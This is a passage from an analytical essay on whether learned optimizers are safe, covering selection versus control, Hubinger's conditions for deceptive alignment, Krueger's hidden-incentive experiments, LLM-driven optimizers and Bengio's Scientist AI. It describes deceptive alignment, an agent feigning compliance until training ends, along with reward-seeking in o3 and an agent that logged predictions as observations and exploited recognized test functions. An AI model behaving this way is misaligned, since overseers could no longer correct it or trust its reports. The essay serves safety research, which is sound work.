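*Selection vs Control* lists three conditions for pure selection: the process can try any option, an option's quality does not depend on earlier choices, and only the final output matters. A controller takes a single path and bears the consequences of every step. Demski classes the multi-armed bandit as control, even though its arms never change, because the player actually receives each outcome. Testing wing designs in simulation fits selection well. Testing treatments on a series of real patients fits control, because a wasted query means giving a patient the wrong drug.

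Even in a simulation, the distinction between search and control is less clear when queries use a lot of resources. Demski points out that a search algorithm that must limit its evaluations is a kind of controller, since it cannot undo an evaluation. The third premise is therefore safest where queries are harmless and use few resources, which is also where people least need a learned optimizer.

### Three conditions for deceptive alignment

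Hubinger and colleagues illustrate deceptive alignment with an agent in a three-by-three grid. The agent runs five times, and only the first two runs are training. Training rewards reaching corner A, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B in as many of the five runs as possible. If it goes to B during training, training replaces its objective with A. An agent that knows all this can either go to B immediately and reach it once, or go to A twice and then reach B three times. The second plan is better by its own objective, so the agent does what training rewards until training ends.

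They propose that deceptive alignment requires three things:

- The system has an objective that extends across parameter updates, the changes training makes to its weights.
- It can model the fact that a process is selecting it for a particular base objective, and has some idea of what that objective is.
- It expects the threat of modification to end eventually, either because training stops or because of something the system does.

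If a system doesn't meet the first condition, the effect of an update on it has no bearing on its objective. Without the second, it doesn't represent any connection between its current behavior and its later objective. Without the third, waiting doesn't help it achieve that objective.

A network like that of Chen and colleagues is trained only on functions from a Gaussian process. Each run starts with an empty memory and a new function drawn independently of the network's earlier behavior. The training score covers one run. Nothing the network does in that run can make the next function easier, and the score would not count the benefit if it could. An objective that extends across updates would earn no extra reward, so training does not push the network toward one. This does not prove that such an objective is impossible, but it would have to arise by accident.

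The second condition is not entirely clear-cut. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a system can learn about its selection process piece by piece, because a better prior over likely tasks improves its score. The network does learn such a prior. They also suggest that a system might discover the selection process by examining its prior and inferring why it receives these tasks, though they expect this to require a much more advanced system. Neither a prior over smooth functions nor the network's inputs contain information about weights or updates.

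The third condition concerns what the system expects, so fixed weights alone do not satisfy it. The network's weights are fixed once it is in use, but it has no way to represent that. Its one clue is a longer running time, which Hubinger and colleagues list as a difference from training that a system could detect. A network trained on runs of 30 queries, for example, has never made a thirty-first. A deceptive optimizer could use this clue to change its behavior. Chen and colleagues' networks did stop exploring after about 30 queries, but a habit learned from short runs explains this without deception.

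So the fourth premise holds for these networks, but it excludes only one kind of misalignment. An optimizer that pursues a proxy such as lift can fail even if none of the three conditions is met, because this failure doesn't require any knowledge of its training.

### Changing one feature at a time

The network fails the conditions because of how its designers trained it and which inputs they allowed it to receive. The table shows what happens when only one of these features changes.

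| Change | Objective that spans updates | Model of being selected | Expectation that updates will end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer horizon | Only if the weights change during a run | No | No |
| Memory carried between runs | No pressure from memory alone | Possible, if the memory reveals the updates | Possible, for an advanced system |
| Training scores that span several runs | Encouraged, if the weights change between those runs | No | No |
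| Text describing the task | No | Possible, if the network understands the text | Possible, if the network understands the text |

A longer horizon gives an optimizer more reason to sacrifice early queries for later ones, but its objective still ends with the run. If the system keeps learning while in use, however, a single run can span many weight updates. For example, if the weights are updated after every ten queries of a thousand-query run, an objective that covers only that run extends across about a hundred updates.

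Hubinger and colleagues note that a system with memory carried between runs could build on its earlier reasoning, and might learn what training rewards faster than the updates correct its objective. The memory could also let it detect that updates are happening. But if training scores each run alone, it doesn't reward the network for storing information that would help in the next run.

Suppose an exploratory query lowers the current run's score by 2 points but leaves a record that raises the next run's score by 5. Training discourages the query if the runs are scored separately, but rewards it with a net gain of 3 if their scores are combined. If the weights stay fixed for both runs, the two are just one longer run. If the weights change in between, training rewards behavior that improves the score only after an update.

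Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested a small version of this. Their agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its own future self, and its reward at each step was

reward = (1 if it cooperated last time) − (½ if it cooperates now) − ½

Cooperating lowers the present reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −½, but a learner that counts only the present reward should defect. Ordinary training produced defectors, as intended.

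The researchers then added an outer loop that trained several agents in parallel and regularly replaced the worst with copies of the best. Many agents now sacrificed present reward for future reward, although the reward itself had not changed. A different outer loop, which summed the reward over the last T steps, had this effect only when T was greater than 1. Replacing the worst agents produced the effect even when T was 1, possibly because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago and is receiving the benefit.

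As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the agents among copies of the environment, so that each agent's sacrifice benefited a different agent. This greatly reduced the effect, though up to 20% of choices were still cooperative when populations were small and replacement was frequent. It did not work well in a more complicated simulation of news recommendation. Drawing a fresh function for every run protects ordinary learned optimizers in much the same way, since no run inherits anything from the one before. A company could unintentionally weaken that protection by keeping whichever of its continually trained optimizers had the best record over a year.

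Each of these agents had a single adjustable parameter, so they show a tendency that spans updates, not a plan. It is also debatable whether such a tendency counts as an inner-alignment failure. Hubinger had proposed a similar experiment in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, and a commenter replied that an agent that maximizes reward across episodes may be doing what the whole learning scheme selected for. Hubinger agreed that one could call this an outer-alignment problem but considered it an important safety concern either way.

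Text could convey almost anything about training. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a system that forecasts technology stocks and learns about its own situation from the AI news it receives to improve its forecasts. But a network trained from scratch on functions with short captions would learn only the words that help it find peaks. Text makes a large difference if the network already understands language when this training starts.

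No single change meets all three conditions, but the changes are compatible. Each makes an optimizer more useful, so designers have commercial reasons to combine them.

### Optimizers built on language models

*Training Diffusion Language Models for Black-Box Optimization* (2026) sorts earlier uses of language models in this field into predictors, which estimate the value of a given design, and generators, which propose designs. SemanticOpt does both, since at each step it outputs the next setting to try, with a predicted mean and standard deviation.

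To create the training data, Meindl and colleagues drew functions from Gaussian processes and had a second language model invent practical problems, such as choosing a lighting recipe for indoor crops. HEBO, a strong Bayesian optimizer, then searched each function with three different surrogates, and the best runs became the examples for the model to imitate. The researchers trained a small set of added weights and left the original model, Qwen 3.5 27B, unchanged so that it would keep its general knowledge. In use, the model proposes its first five settings from the description alone.

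The table shows scores after 25 evaluations. A score of 1 is the optimum, and 0 is the value of a typical random point.

| Method | Average of nine benchmarks | Airfoil design | Neural-network design |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticOpt | 0.904 | 0.797 | 0.931 |
| GPT-5.4, not tuned for the task | 0.889 | 0.581 | 0.999 |
| HEBO with a Gaussian process | 0.872 | 0.738 | 0.803 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, not tuned | 0.822 | 0.462 | 0.956 |

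SemanticOpt's average lead over GPT-5.4 is small compared with the uncertainty on most individual benchmarks, but the untuned models often started well and then stopped improving. GPT-5.4 did best on benchmarks with public data, so it may have memorized good answers. On benchmarks GPT-5.4 had won, SemanticOpt finished ahead when it started from GPT-5.4's first five settings.

Language models have had trouble with the repetitive part of the search. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe et al., 2026) compared methods for tuning 14 settings used to train a small language model. Two language-model methods ran out of memory on 48% and 61% of their trials, compared with 56% for random search and 11% for the classical method TPE. The language models had access to every earlier failure but apparently did not learn which settings to avoid. The best results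 came from a hybrid in which a classical optimizer shared its internal state with a language model, which could override it on 30% of the trials.

Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, gave the language model more control. Their agent, Sara, is a general-purpose model with no special training (Claude Opus 4.8 in most experiments). It operates a Bayesian-optimization program through typed commands. Between queries it can request predictions, narrow the search region, switch acquisition functions or redefine the objective. It also makes the final choice of each query.

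Sara did about as well as a leading conventional package when it had no description of the problem, and much better on simulated chemical reactions when it had one. On one of these reactions, its median distance from the best possible yield was 0.34, compared with 7.4 for the package and 38.8 for LLAMBO, in which a language model proposes queries without using a Gaussian process.

### What broad knowledge does to the premises

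The first premise is weaker here because the designers asked for only some of what the model learned. SemanticOpt's final training stage taught it to imitate an optimizer, HEBO, but the underlying model had already been trained for other purposes, and the method deliberately preserves the results of that training. If those results include a tendency to seek reward, like the one Højmark and colleagues measured in o3, imitating HEBO would not necessarily remove it.

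The second premise depends on the network taking its target from the results of its queries. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) tested this in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*. They had language models choose which genes to disable in simulated experiments to find "hits" that strongly affect a cell. In one condition, they shuffled the results so that each gene was paired with a different gene's result. On one dataset, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 59.4 hits with true results and 57.6 with shuffled ones. On three of the other four datasets, it did slightly better with shuffled results.

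Each run tested 640 genes from a pool of more than 18,000 that contained 654 hits, so random choices would have found about 23 hits. The model did more than twice as well as chance even though the results gave it no useful information. A purely numerical optimizer could not do this if it had no way to distinguish the points at the start. A language model's good performance is therefore not evidence that the run-time results guide its choices.

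That model dates from 2024, and newer systems clearly do use results in some settings, since Sara could not otherwise have kept up with Bayesian optimization on undescribed problems. The evidence is still mixed. *FGSS-BO* (October 2026) describes a language-model optimizer that keeps and updates a set of hypotheses about the problem. Shuffling only the feedback for those hypotheses made no clear difference to the best result, but there were just six pairs of runs, and another part of the system still received the true history.

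Sara is designed to be able to edit the objective, which also weakens the second premise. In the demonstration, it began by looking for the best model within a compute limit. The experimenters then asked for the whole trade-off between quality and compute use, so Sara made compute use a second objective and kept using the data it had. Sara made this change on instruction, but Brunzema and colleagues also intend such agents to reframe problems in response to evidence, which would leave more of the target to the agent's judgment.

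The third premise fails when the system can do more than choose a point. Sara runs shell commands and records the result of each experiment itself. In early tests it occasionally recorded predictions instead of observations, until the researchers prohibited this in its instructions. This may have been a simple error, and there is no sign that it served a hidden goal. But in the numerical systems, ordinary code writes the history, so the network can't make this mistake. One agent that Ferreira and colleagues tested could rewrite the training program instead of adjusting its settings, which makes its options even harder to list in advance.

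The fourth premise's second condition is now easy to meet, because public text describes how developers train language models. The o3 experiments found behavior that depended on what the model believed its grader would reward. Language models can also infer much about their situation from numbers alone. Brunzema and colleagues disguised their standard test functions by renaming the variables and moving the optimum, yet a version of Sara without the Bayesian tools recognized some of the functions from the results and exploited what it knew about them. The third condition is also fairly easy to meet, because it is common knowledge that developers release models after training.

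The first condition, an objective that spans updates, is therefore the most important one left. Imitating separate HEBO runs gives SemanticOpt no reason to acquire such an objective, and seeking reward on the current task, as o3 did, does not require one. Whether any earlier stage of a language model's training produces one is an open question that measuring optimization performance can't settle.

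An optimizer can use a language model's knowledge without giving the model these choices. *BOReFT* (Agarwal, Angell and colleagues, 2026) leaves a language model's weights fixed and learns a small set of numerical controls that alter its activations. Each setting of the controls makes the model generate a different word or molecule. Ordinary Bayesian optimization then searches over the settings, using scores from an external program. The method found higher-scoring molecules than strong language-model methods did on two of three tasks. Most of the original reassurance applies again because, although the language model determines which candidates are available, hand-written code with a known objective chooses among them.

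### Harmless optimizers and harmless optimization

The four premises could support either the conclusion that present learned optimizers are harmless or the conclusion that mesa-optimization in general is harmless.

The premises support the first conclusion well for the small numerical networks, provided that every permitted query is safe and someone checks the final answer before acting on it. They support it only partly for optimizers built on language models. SemanticOpt can still do little except propose settings, but an agent with shell access is safe only if its environment and underlying model are also safe.

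The premises do not support the second conclusion, because none of them is about internal search. They describe who asked for the optimizer, what it receives, what it can do and how training scored it. All four would also be true of a network that turned histories into queries by a fixed rule, without searching. And if someone connected the search to a wider set of actions, the premises could become false while the search stayed the same. This is a realistic possibility because, as Demski notes, the best known way to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it.

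The good safety record of numerical optimizers does not support the argument either. Someone who believes that mesa-optimizers are dangerous whenever they have harmful options would expect no disasters from networks that can only output points in a safe search space, and so would someone who believes that mesa-optimizers are never dangerous. The record is equally likely under both views, so it is no reason to favor one over the other. Evidence that mesa-optimizers are never dangerous would have to come from systems that search internally and have harmful options available.

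## Learned experiment selection in a scientific AI without goals

A network that chooses laboratory experiments has more consequential options than one that proposes points on a simulated function. A prominent plan for building powerful AI without goals includes such a network. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. They want it to speed up research, which requires choosing which experiments to run.

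### How the Scientist AI would choose experiments

The proposed system, Scientist AI, has a world model, which generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. The system keeps many theories at once and weights each by its posterior probability. Bengio and colleagues contrast this design with reinforcement learning, in which an agent changes the world to raise its reward. Training Scientist AI would change only its parameters to fit a fixed body of data, and the system would carry no memory from one question to the next.

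Research would run in a cycle in which the system proposes experiments that are likely to distinguish the theories it rates as plausible, people perform or simulate them, and the results are added to the data. There are too many possible experiments to score one by one, so Bengio and colleagues would train a separate network, the experiment generator, to propose informative ones. They would use GFlowNets (generative flow networks), a method for training a network to sample higher-scoring options more often. Here, the score is an estimate of how much an experiment would reduce uncertainty about the theories.

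Another network would supply the estimates, and it would learn from simulated experiments. For each training example, the current generator proposes an experiment x, the world model supplies a relevant theory θ, and the system draws a result y as if θ were true. The standard formula for information gain then gives the training target:

log₂ [P(y | θ, x) / P(y | x)]

If θ gave the result a probability of 0.8 and the average over all theories gave it 0.4, the target would be 1 bit. The average of these targets over theories and results equals the expected information gain of the experiment.

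Neither network is rewarded for laboratory results, and Bengio and colleagues conclude that scientific research may not need agents. They still see a risk that a system designing real experiments would tamper with its sources of information. To prevent this, they propose excluding such tampering from the permitted experiments and having the system treat its own computations as outside the world it reasons about. The Scientist AI would also serve as a guardrail that screens proposed experiments for danger.

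### Why a choice differs from a prediction

Training can score a prediction against existing data, but a choice of experiment determines what happens next in the laboratory, and its score depends on what follows.

Suppose a chemist wants the highest yield from a reaction and can run it at 60 °C or 100 °C. An optical assay reads 70 for the cooler run and 90 for the hotter one. The true yields are 70 and 40, because at 100 °C the reaction also produces an impurity that absorbs the same light and adds 50 points to the reading. Chromatography is slower, but it could reveal the error because it separates the product from the impurity.

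A selector that seeks high readings will repeat the hot run. A selector that seeks information will choose the experiment with the highest expected information gain:

EIG(x) = H(θ | history) − E_y[H(θ | history, x, y)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 0 when one theory is certain and 1 bit when two theories are equally likely. The formula subtracts the expected uncertainty after the experiment from the selector's current uncertainty.

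One theory is that an impurity inflates the hot reading, and the other is that the assay is accurate. Both predict that a repeated optical test will read 90, so repeating it has an expected information gain of zero. Suppose chromatography returns a low value 99% of the time if there is an impurity and 1% of the time if there is not. The table shows how much a selector expects to learn from chromatography and what true yield the selector then predicts at 100 °C.

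| Prior probability of an impurity | Expected gain from chromatography | Predicted yield after one low result | After two low results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.92 bits | 40.5 | 40.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 bits | 44.2 | 40.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.006 bits | 85.5 | 44.6 |

In the last row, the selector's prior assigns such a high probability to the assay being accurate that the one measurement that would correct this prior has almost no expected information gain, so the selector would probably use the run for something else. Selecting experiments for information instead of high readings therefore removes the incentive to repeat the hot run, but it does not protect against a poor prior.

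What the selector is uncertain about also matters. No experiment can change a law of nature, so the only way to become less uncertain about one is to learn. But a selector could become less uncertain about tomorrow's state of a bacterial culture by sterilizing the culture today. It might do this if it counted any fall in uncertainty as a success. Bengio and colleagues raise a similar concern about an AI that maximizes the long-term accuracy of its predictions, since it could do well by making the world more predictable. Their experiment generator avoids the simplest version of the problem because its score concerns theories.

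### What LawZero has published since

In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that develops AI intended to be safe by design. Its more recent publications put much less emphasis on choosing experiments. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) write that the system does not perform experiments or want any understanding beyond what it can deduce from past data. If two theories fit the data equally well, it averages over them and has no drive to find an experiment that would separate them.

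This does not strictly contradict the 2025 proposal, in which people ran the experiments and a separate network chose them, but it leaves open whether that network counts as goal-directed. Fornasiere and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A selector that picks experiments to get high readings clearly qualifies. A selector that picks them to gain information has a preference about its own uncertainty, but it satisfies that preference by changing what happens in the laboratory.

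Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) followed in July with a formal safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They require training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning it never favors one version of the predictor over another because of what happens when people use its predictions. The predictor may still forecast the consequences of an action. Later observations of those consequences can enter training only as part of a new, larger dataset for a later run.

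They also consider whether training could produce an inner optimizer of the kind Hubinger and colleagues describe. Their reply does not depend on how such an optimizer would work. They argue that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, each of which makes a harmful output look safe to the guardrail. Very few of the possible predictors at any given level of training loss would make that pattern of errors, and consequence-invariant training has no signal that favors those few. The resulting bound is

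P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training starts, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines. The difficult part is to show that R and C are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice.

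The bound helps little with the chemist's problem. It applies to harms that need many coordinated errors, but a single wrong belief about the assay is enough to waste a campaign on hot runs. Bengio and colleagues explicitly leave honest, uncoordinated mistakes out of scope.

The safety case also takes the dataset as given, but an experiment selector determines what the next dataset contains. If the selector favors hot runs and the laboratory measures them optically, the next predictor will learn from records that overstate the yield, even if its training is perfectly consequence-invariant. How much this misleads the predictor depends largely on how the laboratory records the result. Bengio and colleagues treat directly measured values as facts and most other statements as claims that somebody made. A careless conversion of laboratory records could turn the true statement "the assay read 90"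 into the false statement "the yield was 90". They assume that nobody has chosen the data to steer the predictor, and they leave such attacks to future work. A selector with a wrong belief could distort the data in much the same way, even though it is not an attacker.

The safety of larger, more agentic systems built around the predictor is also out of scope. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the safety case, describes such systems as a current research direction. Separate code that people can audit would carry out the system's actions. The safety case requires this code to make every selection by explicit, audited criteria. The formula for expected information gain could meet that requirement. It is much less clear that a trained experiment generator could, because its criterion would be spread through its weights.

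The essay *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the whole restriction is a mistake. It says that actively seeking information tends to be the best way to do science, so a system that cannot do this will fall behind its rivals. It adds that understanding the world may be impossible without acting on it. This last point has some merit, because passive observations can fit "A causes B" and "B causes A" equally well. But the predictor does not have to act itself. People or ordinary code can choose the interventions, and the predictor can learn from the results. The argument about competition is harder to dismiss. Its strength depends on how much better a trained selector would be than a written rule.

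### Measure, prior or internal objective

Suppose the chemist's selector is a network that its developers trained to maximize measured yield, and it keeps recommending 100 °C. This is a failure of outer alignment, because the fault is in the measure. Training rewarded high readings, and the hot run has the highest reading, so even a perfect optimizer with accurate beliefs about the impurity would make the same choice. The chemist loses 30 points of true yield as a result.

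Suppose the developers had rewarded true yield, measured by chromatography, and the selector receives chromatography results during use. If it still recommends 100 °C after one low result, the cause may be its prior. A selector that gave the impurity a prior probability of 0.001 would predict a yield of 85.5 at 100 °C after that result, well above the 70 available at 60 °C. After a second low result, its prediction would fall to 44.6, and it should switch to 60 °C.

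An internal objective is probably at fault only if the selector recommends 100 °C despite predicting a low yield there. Something similar may have happened when one FICBO variant kept following lift.

| Fault | Predicted true yield at 100 °C after two low results | Recommendation after two low results | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure: training rewarded the reading | May be accurate | 100 °C | Reward true yield |
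| Prior: too much trust in the assay | 44.6, down from about 90 | 60 °C | Include more faulty assays in training |
| Internal objective: seeks high readings | Accurate | 100 °C | Train on cases where reading and yield diverge, or replace the learned criterion |

Developers could not tell from the recommendations alone whether the reward was a poor measure or the selector had learned a wrong internal objective, though they would know which reward they had used. To tell a wrong internal objective from an extremely strong prior, they would also need the selector's predictions, which are easy to obtain only if a separate component makes them.

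The faults can also occur together. A selector trained on readings might learn to select for them, rely too much on the assay, and keep doing both after its developers correct the reward, until further training changes it.

### What physical experiments add

Each experiment changes the laboratory, because it consumes material and may leave something behind, whereas an optimizer can query a sampled function any number of times without changing it.

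Suppose a run at an extreme setting leaves a film on the optical sensor, and the film adds 5 points to every later reading. In a campaign of ten runs, making the extreme run first adds 45 points to the total. A policy trained in that laboratory to maximize the total would therefore score higher by dirtying the sensor, even if the extreme run itself read 40 points lower than the alternative. Training would strengthen the habit of starting with an extreme run, just as it would strengthen a habit of exploring early, even if the policy had no concept of a sensor.

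A network trained only on sampled functions could not learn this habit, because its choices in training never affected later readings in this way. Expected improvement would also give no credit for the film, because it scores only the next reading. This myopia is usually a weakness, but here it is an advantage. Once the film was there, it would still mislead both methods, as a corrupted reading would mislead any optimizer.

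Early results also determine which experiments the selector runs later. If a fault makes the reading for a good setting too low, a selector that favors high readings will avoid that setting and may never collect the data that would correct the error. If a temporary fault makes the reading for a poor setting too high, the selector will try it again, and the new readings will probably correct the error. The errors left in the laboratory's records will therefore tend to be underestimates of settings that the selector never tried again.

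*α-PFN* reports a milder effect of this kind. Earlier networks for Bayesian optimization were trained on points scattered evenly over the search space, but an optimizer's queries cluster around promising regions. This mismatch appeared to hurt performance in higher dimensions, so *α-PFN* trains its networks on histories that imitate the clustering.

### Where an unintended objective could be

Developers can give training more or less of the work of choosing an experiment, and this affects where an unintended objective could arise.

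| Design | What training rewards | What people write | Where an unintended objective could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned predictor with a written rule | Accurate predictions | The score and the final comparison | In predictions that are wrong in a way that favors certain experiments |
| Network that reproduces a known rule's scores (α-PFN) | Agreement with calculated scores | The final comparison | In scores that depart from the rule on unfamiliar data |
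| Policy trained end to end | Good results | The reward, and often the list of candidates | Anywhere between the history and the choice |

Hubinger and colleagues' argument for hard-coding optimization supports the designs with more hand-written code, because a network gains less from learning its own search when code already does the searching. But in their version the objective is still learned, and a hand-written search optimizes a bad objective as effectively as a good one. A learned predictor with a hand-written rule is safer in this respect because people write the objective too. If the rule is expected improvement in true yield, nothing in the network can change the goal to high optical readings. The network can still wrongly predict that the hot run has a high true yield. Many different networks fit the training data equally well but make different predictions about new chemistry,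 and the rule cannot identify which of them is right.

A thorough search can make such errors worse. If 1,000 experiments are all equally useless and their predicted scores contain random errors, the one with the highest score will look about 3.2 standard deviations better than it is, compared with about 1.5 for ten experiments. Because the search selects for overestimates, a safeguard that relies on written search needs a predictor that also indicates how uncertain its scores are.

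The experiment generator in the 2025 proposal falls between α-PFN and an end-to-end policy. One network learns to reproduce calculated information gains, and the generator learns to propose experiments that this network scores highly. If the network scores some kind of experiment too highly, the generator will learn to propose more of that kind. Bengio and colleagues could reduce this risk by having ordinary code rescore the generator's proposals with the exact formula, at least for the few experiments a laboratory is about to run.

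### What α-PFN gains by learning the rule

α-PFN shows how much time a laboratory could save by learning the scores instead of calculating them. It reproduces a family of rules called entropy search, which choose queries for the information they give about the maximum of the target function. Depending on the version, the unknown is the location of the maximum, x*, its value, or both. For the location, the score is

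gain(x) = H(y | history, x) − E[H(y | history, x, x*)]

This compares the current uncertainty about the result y with the uncertainty that would remain if the optimizer already knew x*. Information gain is symmetric, so the difference is also how much observing y is expected to reveal about x*. The usual way to estimate the second term is slow because it involves drawing many plausible functions from the surrogate, finding the maximum of each, and averaging over them.

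The researchers replaced this calculation in two stages. They first trained a base network to predict y both with and without information about the maximum, which they could supply because they had generated the functions themselves. The difference in entropy between the two predictions is the gain for one function. They then trained α-PFN to predict these gains from the history alone. The average of its predicted distribution is the expected gain, and computing it takes only one pass through the network per candidate.

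On one hyperparameter-tuning problem, using α-PFN cut the computing time for a whole optimization run from 100.2 minutes to 1.4. The smallest improvement was from 48.8 minutes to 30.0. Training the base network took about 13 hours on four high-end processors, and training each version of α-PFN took about 16 hours on four others, but the researchers had to train them only once.

α-PFN usually optimized about as well as the slow calculation. Its networks had trained on functions of up to six dimensions with up to 50 observations, and they worked reasonably well on problems with as many as 16 dimensions and runs of 100 queries. When the noise was well above its usual level in training, α-PFN got worse at about the same rate as the method it imitates. But the learned score can depart from the rule it was meant to reproduce. α-PFN did less well on some functions unlike those in training, and the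 version that seeks information about the maximum value often did worse than the slow calculation on one collection of tuning problems.

The researchers tested α-PFN only on computers, as Meindl and colleagues did with ZeroShotOpt and Blumer and colleagues with FICBO. Such tests can't show how a trained selector would behave when a run leaves a film on the sensor. They also overstate the value of speed to the chemist. Saving an hour and a half over a whole run matters if each query takes seconds, but not if each is a day-long synthesis. A laboratory with slow experiments can therefore calculate the exact score every time, and it loses little by keeping the objective in code that people can read.
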